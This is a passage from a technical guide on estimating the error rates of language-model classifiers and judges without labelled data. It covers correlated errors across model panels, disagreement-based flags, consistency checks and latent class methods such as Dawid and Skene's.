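Building a panel from different companies' models, as is usually advised, helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's study, pairs from the same family had error correlations of about 0.44, and pairs from different families averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs all crossed families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Chen found similarly small differences, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on an easier mix of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. On forecasting questions, Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*,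 found a mean error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

Lower correlation also buys less than it seems to. If two models each have an error rate of p and their errors have a correlation of r, both are wrong on this share of items:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

When each model's error rate p is 20%, cutting the correlation r between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of claims both get wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. A less accurate second model can easily cancel this gain. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found this drop in correlation when it paired models from different families instead of the same family. The study used two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdict on a set of claims from its internal activations. Pairing across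 families lowered the rate at which both models accepted a false claim from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

Matching the models' ability seems to matter more. Chen tested all 455 three-model panels from a pool of 15. On average, the majority vote scored 10 points below the panel's best member on the harder questions and 2 points below on the easier ones, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. When the members were about equally good, a mixed panel of three beat three samples from the single best model by 2.7 points on average. The error correlation was 0.42 in the mixed panel and 0.80 between samples from one model, so the three votes were worth about 1.6 and 1.2 independent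 votes, respectively. With three calls per item, it is therefore better to ask three comparable models once each than to ask one model three times.

Panels did help in some studies of text labelling. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, found that the majority vote of three models generally agreed with human labels better than single models did, particularly when the three came from different families. Five models did slightly worse than three. Nakamura and colleagues found that a majority vote across models raised agreement with individual human coders by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, about as much as a majority vote across the humans did (0.08).

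A better way to choose a panel may be to measure how differently the models write, which requires no labels. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. For each pair, they measured how much shorter the two models' answers became when a compression program processed them together, correcting for length and the characters used. Pairs whose answers had less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Five-model panels chosen for this diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels, a modest improvement.

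### A small model as the second opinion

The second opinion can also come from a much simpler model. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (Chen, Yin and Tsang, 2025) compares the language model, called the teacher, with a student called MiniLM. The student is a small program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. It receives labels for about 5% of the items and gives each remaining item the label of the examples it most resembles. The teacher labels each item twice, once alone and once with the student's label in the prompt. If all three labels match, the item goes into the consistent group. Otherwise, it goes into the inconsistent group.

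GPT-4o Mini's labels were much more accurate on the consistent items than on the inconsistent ones. On Banking77, a set of customer requests to a bank, they were right on 93.0% of the consistent items and 49.4% of the inconsistent ones. Across all ten datasets, the averages were 87% and 32%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. For Reddit posts, the sizes and accuracies of the two groups imply an overall accuracy of about 36%, but the paper reports 57%.

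Chen and colleagues also use the ratio of consistent to inconsistent items to choose between language models. Of the four models they compared, Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest ratio on all ten datasets and was the most accurate on six, so using the ratio did no better than always picking Gemini. The method requires someone to label 5% of the items for the student, and comparing the teacher's answers with those labels would estimate its accuracy directly. The student is more useful for sorting the remaining 95%.

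### When disagreement is a useful flag

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) calls agreement weak evidence that an output is correct, because models share training data and defaults, but calls disagreement strong evidence that "something deserves a look". In its example, the test system had accepted a faulty translation, and the fault was found only because a second model, which was being tried out to save money, behaved differently on the same task.

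A flag saves effort when it marks a small group of items that contains a large share of the errors. In Na and Kim's test, the three models disagreed on 69 of the 470 comments, which included 30 of the panel's 47 mismatches with the human labels. A reviewer could have found 64% of the mismatches by reading 15% of the comments. Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 pairs, which contained about 90% of the majority's errors, but a reviewer would still have had to read about two thirds of the pairs, which saves little effort.

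With a large panel, the size of the split is a better guide to the majority's accuracy than the presence of dissent. In Kohli's data, the majority was right on 90.9% of unanimous pairs, 78.7% of those with one dissenter and 62.9% of those that split seven to two. When the split was five to four, it was right less than half the time. A reviewer with limited time can start by checking the pairs with the closest votes.

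The second model has to be good enough for its disagreement to be informative, but it need not be better than the first. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a second model's response to an answer predicted errors better than measures of the first model's own uncertainty that required similarly little computation. On questions that mainly tested knowledge, a second model of similar size but different design was enough. However, in the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, disagreement exposed only about two fifths of the more accurate model's mistakes.

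Items that models disagree on can also be hard for people. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) had three models judge whether companies' reports complied with accounting rules and sent the 44% of items on which they disagreed to human analysts. The rarest label, "complied", made up 10.3% of the analysts' labels but only 4.4% of the models' labels for the full set, so selecting items by disagreement helped to find examples of it. But when the analysts all labelled the same 161 of these items, any two of them agreed only 66% of the time.

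When a disagreement may have no single right answer, the reviewer's task is to understand it. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of public comments, showed four models one another's labels and let them revise their own. It then directed human readers to the comments on which the models still disagreed and to the passages each model had quoted to support its reading.

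## What contradictions and disagreements can prove

If two models give the same message different labels, at least one of them is wrong. Likewise, if one model agrees both that a message asks for medical advice and that it doesn't, at least one of its answers is wrong. An evaluator can count such conflicts to prove that a classifier has made errors, without knowing any correct labels. This gives only a minimum number of errors, because wrong answers that are consistent with each other produce no conflicts.

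### Counting errors from disagreements

In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses logic to work out which scores a group of classifiers could have earned, given how they agreed and disagreed.

Suppose two classifiers each label 100 messages as medical or not medical, and they disagree on 30. On each of those 30 messages, one classifier is right and the other is wrong, which makes 30 errors. On the other 70, they are either both right or both wrong. So:

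total errors = disagreements + 2 × shared errors

The evaluator sees the 30 disagreements but not the shared errors, so can be certain only that the two classifiers made at least 30 errors in total. If both were more than 85% accurate, each would have made fewer than 15 errors, and the total would be below 30. At least one of them must therefore be no more than 85% accurate.

An earlier paper, *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023), states the same relation in terms of rates. It holds whether or not the classifiers' errors are independent. Correlated errors make the minimum less informative, because when two classifiers make the same error, the total number of errors rises by two but the number of disagreements doesn't change.

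When there are three or more labels, both classifiers can be wrong on an item where they disagree, but the total is still at least the number of disagreements. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, gives a small real example. GPT-4 and a group of researchers, voting as one, each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the first answer, the second or a tie. They disagreed on nine pairs, so at least one of them made five or more errors and was at most 80% accurate. Measured against the majority view of human experts, the two were right on 15 and 14 pairs, which makes 21 errors, more than twice the proven minimum. (The other 2025 paper lists the pairs one by one and gives slightly different counts, but the minimum is again less than half the total.)

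Disagreement proves less about each model in a larger panel, because one model's error is enough to cause it. Na and Kim's three models disagreed on 69 of 470 comments. The errors could be spread evenly across the three, so this proves only that at least one model was wrong on at least 23 comments, about 5% of the total.

### Alarms

An evaluator can turn this reasoning into an alarm by setting a required accuracy and checking whether any possible answer key would let every classifier meet it. If none would, at least one classifier falls short. If the requirement is 90%, two classifiers could make at most 20 errors between them on 100 messages, so 30 disagreements would set off the alarm. At 80%, they could make up to 40 errors, so 30 disagreements would not set it off.

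Setting a separate accuracy requirement for each label can make the alarm more sensitive. Suppose one classifier labelled 10 of the 100 messages medical and the other labelled 40, including the same 10. They disagree on 30 messages, and both could still be 85% accurate overall. But suppose each classifier must be right on at least 80% of the medical messages and at least 80% of the others. The first classifier flagged only 10 messages, so to meet the requirement for medical messages, there can be at most 12 of them. The second left 60 unflagged, so to meet the requirement for non-medical messages, there can be at most 75 of them, which means at least 25 messages are medical. No answer key satisfies both conditions, so the alarm goes off.

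This calculation used only how often each classifier gave each label. These totals are convenient, but they can hide disagreements about individual messages. Two classifiers could each label 50 of 100 messages medical and disagree on every one. Their totals would match, but comparing their labels message by message would show that their accuracies add up to exactly 100%.

The alarm can never go off when two classifiers give every message the same label. Those labels might all be correct, so agreement can't show that either classifier falls below the required accuracy, however high it is set. The classifiers therefore pass even if both mistake every sick dog for a human patient.

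An alarm also doesn't show which classifier is at fault, and it depends on every item having a correct label. If the labels are contested, the fault may lie in the categories. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests applying the same logic to the people who write answer keys. Two raters who agree on 80% of items, about the rate among the human experts in the chatbot comparisons, can't both be more than 90% accurate if each item has one right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel argues that researchers should report a figure of this kind whenever they build a key from disagreeing experts. This would take almost no effort, although the figure is only an upper limit on the raters' accuracy.

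### Contradictions within one model

An evaluator can also find conflicts using a single model, by asking it questions whose correct answers constrain one another. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for models whose decisions people cannot check directly, because the decisions are better than people's own or too hard to verify. Each check is a rule about how the correct answers must be related when the inputs are related in a certain way. If the model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong.

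One test used the chess program Leela, which plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring the board changed Leela's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%, even in positions where this makes no difference to the game. Another test gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the criminal records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. At least one decision in each of these pairs must be wrong, though lawyers might disagree about which.

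The simplest rule uses two complementary claims, of which exactly one is true. For example, "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" is false and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" is true. If the evaluator asks about each claim separately, there are four possible results:

| True claim | False claim | What the evaluator sees without a key |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Rejected | One accepted, one rejected |
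| Rejected | Accepted | One accepted, one rejected |
| Accepted | Accepted | A contradiction |
| Rejected | Rejected | A contradiction |

When one claim in a pair is true and the other is false, a model that accepts both or rejects both contradicts itself, and exactly one of its two answers is wrong. If a model contradicts itself on 8% of pairs, at least 4% of its answers are wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because the model may also accept the false claim and reject the true one. This is called a flip, and it makes both answers wrong, but without an answer key it looks the same as a correct pair.

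Recent models still contradict themselves. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37–71% of cases. The rate was about 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The open-weight models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it.

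Few classification prompts look like these questions, so the rates may not carry over. But they suggest that when a model contradicts itself, the wrong answer may be the one to the negated question, in which case the original label was right. Wording the opposite claim without a "not" is probably safer where the language allows it, as with "larger" and "smaller".

### Errors that two models share

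Gorbett and colleagues used complementary claims to find out how much an evaluator can prove about shared errors. They define false agreement as the share of false claims that both models accept. When the models accept false claims at different rates, p₁ and p₂, the earlier formula for two models with equal error rates becomes (with r still the correlation between their errors):

false agreement = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

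The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and correlation accounts for the rest of the overlap. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. Both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and about 2.5% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

Without the correlation, the error rates still set limits on false agreement, known as the Fréchet bounds. False agreement can't exceed the smaller of the two rates, so in this example it lies between 0 and 5%. The lower limit is above zero only when the rates add up to more than 100%. For instance, if one model accepts 70% of false claims and another accepts 60%, they must accept at least 30% of the false claims in common.

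An evaluator without an answer key can't use either calculation, because p₁ and p₂ are shares of the false claims and the evaluator doesn't know which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues therefore measure the share of complementary claim pairs for which both models accept both claims, which they call the consistency floor.

This is a valid minimum because each pair contains exactly one false claim. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is, so every such pair contains a false agreement.

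In their example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. An evaluator can prove these 6 shared errors without labels, which puts the floor at 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim, and the answers alone can't distinguish these pairs from ones where the models agree on the truth.

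No other analysis of the same answers would raise the floor. When the models both accept one claim in a pair but don't both accept the other, the pair contains one false agreement if the shared claim is false and none if it is true. The models' answers are the same either way, so more unlabelled pairs would not show which is the case. The evaluator would have to assume something about which claims are true.

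The same reasoning gives a ceiling on false agreement, since the models might be wrong on every pair where they accept a common claim. This ceiling is rarely useful. For the models' own answers, it was typically 71–94%, depending on the dataset, while actual false agreement was 2–33%.

The share of jointly accepted claims that are false is more useful to someone relying on agreement. Suppose the two models in the example accept a common claim on 80 of the 100 pairs. The floor proves that at least 6 of those 80 agreements, or 7.5%, include a false claim. The true figure is 10, or 12.5%.

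### How much the floor caught

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. For four of the datasets, they could write complementary claims without using the labels. These four covered simple factual statements, yes-or-no questions about a passage, whether one text implied another, and whether a film review was positive or negative.

The floor initially caught 71–98% of the false agreements in the models' answers, but much of this came from a bias towards saying yes. A model that accepts nearly everything will accept both claims in many pairs. When the team raised the threshold for a yes to remove the bias, the floor caught 30–78%.

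With the bias removed, 8–37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false on the three harder datasets, and an evaluator without labels could have used the floor to prove that at least 2–11% were. (These are medians across pairs of models.) In the worst case, the evaluator could have proved less than a third of the errors. On the simple factual statements, less than 3% of the claims that both models accepted were false. All the models answered yes or no immediately, with any reasoning mode switched off, so their error rates may be higher than those of models that reason first.

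The team also tried using probes instead of the models' answers. Probes are simple classifiers that predict a verdict from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). A model might represent a claim as false internally and still answer yes, and two models might reach the same wrong answer through different internal computations. If so, probes on different models should have fewer errors in common than the models' answers do.

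The probes shared fewer errors mainly because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. Across all five datasets, with both set to say yes equally often, false agreement was 13.3% for the models' answers and 9.1% for one kind of probe. The p₁p₂ term, which falls as accuracy rises, accounted for 3.9 points of that 4.2-point drop. The part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%, and the correlation itself was slightly higher for the probes (0.28) than for the answers (0.25). With a second kind of probe, the part due to correlation rose slightly.

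Probes roughly halved false agreement on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, but made no difference on the simple factual statements. Probes also need labelled claims for training, while using the models' own answers does not, so the comparison is mainly useful to teams that have some labels.

Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so mixing model families did little to reduce it. Choosing models purely for low correlation can increase false agreement. On the factual statements, the least correlated pair had a false agreement rate of 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, because the least correlated models were also weaker.

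The probes' confidence gives some indication of which remaining agreements are false, although the floor does not. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close the less confident probe had come to rejecting them. Among the 10% closest to rejection, 23% were false agreements, compared with 10% of all the ranked claims. A reviewer who started with those claims would find more than twice as many false agreements as one who read the same number at random.

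### Why consistent models escape the floor

Making a model more consistent without making it more accurate turns contradictions into flips, which the floor doesn't include. Gorbett and colleagues measured this effect by training some probes on only one claim from each pair and others on both. Training on both pushes a probe towards giving the two claims opposite verdicts. The table shows the share of false agreements that the floor included. The two kinds of probe, "mass-mean" and "logistic", differ in how they draw the line between true and false.

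| Probe and training | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Implication | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, one claim | 81% | 20% | 46% | 32% |
| Mass-mean, both claims | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| Logistic, one claim | 98% | 62% | 60% | 59% |
| Logistic, both claims | 48% | 37% | 39% | 37% |

Training on both claims lowered the share of errors that the floor accounted for in seven of the eight comparisons. In the most extreme case, the mass-mean probes on questions about a passage, both probes flipped in 73% of the false agreements and the floor accounted for only 5% of the errors. The floor therefore became a poorer guide to how many errors were left. This doesn't show that training on both claims made the probes worse, because the percentages are shares of the errors that remained.

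If two models never contradicted themselves or each other, the floor on their errors would be zero even if both were often wrong. A low floor is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and even weaker if the models were trained or prompted to avoid contradictions.

Prompting can also improve one kind of consistency without making a model more consistent in general. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. Serious contradictions between the answers to a question and its opposite fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but serious inconsistencies between answers to paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

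Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.49–0.85 for their combined measures. They then adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove particular contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the targeted checks, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks. An evaluator who uses contradictions to improve a prompt should therefore reserve some checks for testing it.

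### Writing constraints for a label scheme

A classifier that returns one label per item can't contradict itself within a single answer. To look for contradictions, the evaluator has to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each category. Putting each question in its own call is best, because a model with its earlier answers in context can adjust later ones to match.

The definitions of the categories then determine which combinations of answers are impossible. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used two kinds of rule for a system that sorted noun phrases. One was mutual exclusion: nothing is both a city and an animal. The other was subsumption: every cat is an animal, so a phrase labelled "cat" must also count as "animal". A scheme for chatbot messages could use the same rules and a few more:

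| Relation | Questions | Impossible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive labels | Is the main topic health? Is the main topic travel? | Yes to both |
| A complete list of labels | One question for each label, including "other" | No to all |
| Parent and child categories | Does the message name a drug? Does it name a prescription drug? | No to the parent, yes to the child |
| Opposite questions | Does the message ask for medical advice? Is it free of any request for medical advice? | The same answer to both |

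When a set of answers is inconsistent, it contains at least as many errors as the smallest number of answers that would have to change to make it consistent. If a classifier says yes to three mutually exclusive labels, at least two of those answers are wrong. Adding these minimums over all items gives a lower limit on the classifier's errors.

Parent and child rules are useful for schemes with many levels. *Path-Level Structural and Semantic Alignment for Hierarchical Multi-Label Text Classification* (2026) trains a classifier on the structure of the hierarchy, but notes that the labels can still conflict because the classifier predicts each one independently. Developers who fix this by automatically adding the parent category whenever the classifier picks the child should count the conflicts first, because the repair removes the evidence of an error without showing which label was wrong.

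A well-chosen rule can expose even a consistent error. Suppose the definition of medical advice covers only advice about people, but the classifier labels questions about sick dogs as requests for medical advice. The evaluator can also ask it whether the patient is an animal. If the classifier returns yes to both questions, its answers contradict the definition. This check works because it tests the restriction to people, which the classifier has not been applying. Asking whether the message is free of requests for medical advice won't expose the error if the classifier returns no, as it probably will, because that answer is consistent with its original label.

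If the classifier returns probabilities, the rules become equations and inequalities. The probabilities of a claim and its opposite should add up to 1, and a child category should never be more probable than its parent. The evaluator should expect small violations from random variation and so needs a tolerance. Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model's probabilities. They count a violation as a failure if it is at least as large as the violation from giving two opposite outcomes probabilities of 50% and 60%.

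These proofs depend on the consistency rule being true. A question about malaria tablets for a holiday concerns both health and travel, so answering yes to both is a contradiction only if the scheme asks for the main topic. If the opposite of a claim is badly written, both claims can be true or both false, so a classifier that accepts or rejects both may be correct. Before counting violations as errors, someone should read a sample of them to check that the answers conflict.

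## Estimating error rates from unlabelled answers

Contradictions and disagreements establish only a minimum number of classifier errors. To estimate error rates, the evaluator has to assume something about how different classifiers' errors on the same item are related. The usual assumption is that errors are independent given the true label. For example, among messages that ask for medical advice, a classifier is no more likely to miss one that another classifier missed than one the other classifier caught. If so, two classifiers agree more often than chance only because they are accurate, and the evaluator can use their agreement to estimate their accuracy. Statistical models that make this assumption are called latent class models because each item's true class is latent, or hidden.

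The method needs at least three classifiers. With two labels, two classifiers can produce four combinations of answers. Only three of the four frequencies are independent, because they add up to 100%, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence and each classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Three classifiers can produce eight combinations, which gives seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns.

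### Guess, score and guess again

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for errors in patient records, where the true answer may be unavailable. It has four steps:

1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as an answer key. Use them to estimate the prevalence and to build an error table for each rater, showing how often that rater gives each label to items of each true class.
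3. Use the tables to work out how probable each true label is for every item, given all its ratings. Accurate raters now count for more than inaccurate ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose half of a set of messages are medical, and classifiers A, B and C correctly classify 90%, 80% and 70% of both the medical and the non-medical messages. If their errors are independent, all three give the same answer on 51% of the messages. A differs from the other two on 11%, B on 15% and C on 23%. An evaluator without labelled answers sees only these last four percentages, not the classifiers' accuracies.

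Measured against the majority vote, A appears to be right on 89% of messages, B on 85% and C on 77%. The figures for B and C are too high, partly because each of them helped to decide the vote. The next step corrects some of this. When B and C outvote A, the majority vote treats their answer as correct. Under the first estimates, the odds are about 19 (0.85/0.15 × 0.77/0.23) to 8 (0.89/0.11) in favour of B and C, so the method now gives them only a 70% chance of being right. Rebuilding the error tables with these probabilities gives accuracies of 88%, 82% and 72%. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and further rounds gradually bring the estimates to 90%, 80% and 70%.

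Estimating judges' error tables from unlabelled answers has weaknesses even when their errors are independent. The estimates can settle at a local optimum instead of the best solution, so the initial guess matters. The tables also need a lot of data. On a five-point scale, each judge's table has 25 entries, and Ahn (2026) points out in *AGORA* that a few hundred items leave only a few observations for each entry. Ahn's method needs fewer items because it uses the order of the ratings, but it still assumes that judges err independently given an item's true quality.

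A second solution, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, fits the answers equally well, because the three classifiers would agree with one another exactly as often if they all reversed every label. The evaluator has to assume something to rule this out, usually that most of the classifiers are better than random. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to language-model judges, picks whichever solution agrees better with the majority vote.

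### Accuracies from covariances

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, found a more direct route that shows where the information comes from. They code the two labels as +1 and −1 and calculate the covariance of each pair of classifiers, which measures how much their labels vary together. If errors are independent given the true label, then in terms of the acceptance gap:

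covariance = 4 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × first classifier's gap × second classifier's gap

With a prevalence of 50%, the part of the formula before the gaps equals 1. Classifiers A, B and C have gaps of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the covariances are:

- A and B: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- A and C: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- B and C: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

The evaluator sees the covariances and works backwards. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't cancels out the other classifiers' gaps:

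A's gap squared = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

A's gap is therefore 0.8, and its accuracy is (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C.

If the prevalence is unknown, this calculation can only rank the classifiers. At a prevalence of 20%, all three covariances would be 36% smaller, and an evaluator who assumed balanced classes would underestimate every gap. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, showed how to estimate the prevalence too, from the way the labels of three classifiers vary together. Each classifier's sensitivity and specificity then follow from its gap and the share of items it labels positive, its reported rate:

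sensitivity = reported rate + (1 − prevalence) × gap

specificity = 1 − reported rate + prevalence × gap

The classifier from the first section flagged 22% of messages, the true prevalence was 20%, and the gap was 0.6. The formulas give its sensitivity as 0.22 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.70 and its specificity as 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.90.

Similar estimates have worked reasonably well on classifiers built by different people. Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, scored ten teams' entries to a 2011 competition using only the entries' own labels on 16,758 items, then compared the scores with expert judgments. The correlation was high for three of the four measures, so better classifiers tended to get better scores, although all the scores could still be too high. A much simpler method usually did as well as Dawid and Skene's. It builds an answer key by taking each item's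 label from a randomly chosen classifier, scores every classifier against that key, and averages the results over 1,000 such keys.

### When classifiers share errors

Suppose now that A and B keep the same accuracies but make more of the same mistakes. With independent errors, both would be wrong on 2% of messages. If they are both wrong on 5%, their covariance rises from 0.48 to 0.60 and the other two stay the same. The calculation then gives:

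| Classifier | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when A and B share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The method counts all agreement as evidence of accuracy, so the mistakes that A and B share raise their estimated accuracy and lower C's. The correlation between A's and B's errors here is 0.25, well below the average of 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine language models. With three copies of one model, the estimated accuracy would be 100%, however bad the model was.

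The evaluator could not detect the problem from the data, because three independent classifiers with accuracies of about 0.95, 0.84 and 0.68 would produce exactly these covariances. Adding a fourth classifier, D, allows a check. If all errors are independent, the products cov(A,B) × cov(C,D), cov(A,C) × cov(B,D) and cov(A,D) × cov(B,C) are equal. Shared errors between A and B would make them unequal.

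Parisi and colleagues studied a "cartel" of classifiers that share a target other than the truth. A cartel that includes only some of the classifiers can be detected from the covariances, and their method of combining labels still works if the cartel is small. But their formulas imply that a cartel that includes every classifier can't be detected this way. The method then measures how closely each classifier follows the shared target. For example, if all the models treat sick dogs as patients, the method recovers the hidden class "asks for medical advice about a person or an animal", and a model that follows this wrong definition without exception is estimated to make no errors.

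Shared errors can also lead to the wrong label for an item even when the evaluator knows every classifier's error rates. Suppose two copies of a model that is right on 80% of items label a message medical, and an unrelated model that is right on 90% labels it not medical. If both labels are equally common, an evaluator who treats the three as independent will calculate odds of 16 to 9 in favour of "medical", a probability of 64%. But the second copy always gives the same answer as the first and adds no information, so the correct odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 31%.

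In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) construct a three-judge case in which a method that assumes independence picks the wrong label with near certainty, even though it has the judges' correct error rates. They also prove that in some cases, when every judge is better than random, such a method still gets a fixed share of labels wrong however many judges are added. Their alternative includes a term for each pair of judges, and with six language models it did better than the older methods on three labelling tasks. In Kohli's study, Dawid and Skene's method correctly labelled 70.7% of the sentence pairs, slightly below the 72.0% for a plain majority vote.

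Medical researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests with latent class models have long known about this problem. They can add terms for dependence between tests, but the data may then contain too little information for a unique answer (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021, *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*). With three classifiers, there are already seven unknowns and seven frequencies, so adding even one term leaves more unknowns than frequencies. The analyst also has to know which tests depend on each other. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends using knowledge of how the tests work to decide this, such as whether two of them measure the same substance in the blood. Evaluators rarely know as much about language models. For example, the Google and Writer models that gave nearly identical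 wrong answers had no publicly known connection.

In simulations of medical tests, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming the tests' errors were independent biased the results, but much less than treating one imperfect test as the truth. An evaluator who would otherwise use one strong model's labels as the answer key may therefore do better with a latent class model, unless the models share far more errors than the simulated tests did.

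### Ten ratings from one model

Evaluators often apply the same reasoning to repeated runs of one classifier. They count how many of, say, ten runs label an item positive and fit a latent class model to the counts. This model treats the ten ratings as independent given the true label, which is much less plausible for ten runs of one classifier than for ten different classifiers.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this assumption at Google. They had seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judge whether 250 answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, one of which omitted the reference, making 52,500 judgments in all. The answers came from an easier set, in which half were correct, and a harder set, in which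 24% were correct. This gave 42 combinations of model, prompt and set.

On the balanced set, ratings of the same item had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the least correlated model with the standard prompt, doubling the ratings to twenty would raise their worth only from 1.81 to 1.89 independent ratings. Across all 42 combinations, any number of ratings would be worth at most 3.13 independent ones.

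In all 42 combinations, the standard latent class model's 95% interval for the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts) excluded the value from human labels. The model also underestimated the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates every time, typically by 0.31, so it overstated the acceptance gap (one minus that sum) by the same amount.

Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts 10% of non-medical messages, and all ten runs wrongly accept a question about a sick dog. If the runs were independent, this would happen to one non-medical message in ten billion. Under the standard model, in which runs are independent, the message is therefore almost certainly medical. Real classifiers give many items the same label on all ten runs, whether the label is right or wrong. The standard model can fit so many unanimous items only with an estimated error rate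 close to zero.

### Estimating the correlation as well

Zhang and Martinez fix the model by giving each item its own probability of acceptance. A beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, describes how this probability varies among items with the same true label. Each of the ten runs accepts the item independently with that item's probability. This beta-binomial model has one extra unknown, the correlation between two ratings of the same item. With a correlation of 0.8, about 5.5% of non-medical messages would pass all ten runs, so it is no longer nearly impossible for the message about the sick dog to do so. The model also fits the fixed preferences that Zhang, Tang and colleagues found behind GPT-4.1's repeated answers.

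The extra unknown means that each item needs more ratings. The standard model needs three ratings per item, and the beta-binomial model needs five. Four ratings give as many independent frequencies as there are unknowns, but two quite different situations can produce the same frequencies. In one example from the paper, the following two descriptions predict exactly the same counts from four ratings:

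| | Prevalence | False acceptance | False rejection | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 50% | 15% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Second description | 25% | 38% | 5% | 0.71 |

A fifth rating separates them, and Zhang and Martinez prove that five ratings are enough for almost all values of the unknowns. The proof assumes unlimited items and ratings that follow the beta-binomial pattern.

On the balanced set, the repaired model's 95% intervals contained the true prevalence in 19 of 21 combinations, and the true false acceptance rate in just as many. This is a large improvement, but the intervals for false acceptance were 53 percentage points wide on average. An interval that wide, such as 5% to 58%, will often contain the true rate but doesn't help anyone decide whether to use the classifier.

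How well the model worked depended mostly on the acceptance gap. The table groups all 42 combinations by gap. The ranking score is the probability that the model rates a random correct answer as more likely to be correct than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Acceptance gap | Combinations | Ranking score | Average error in prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
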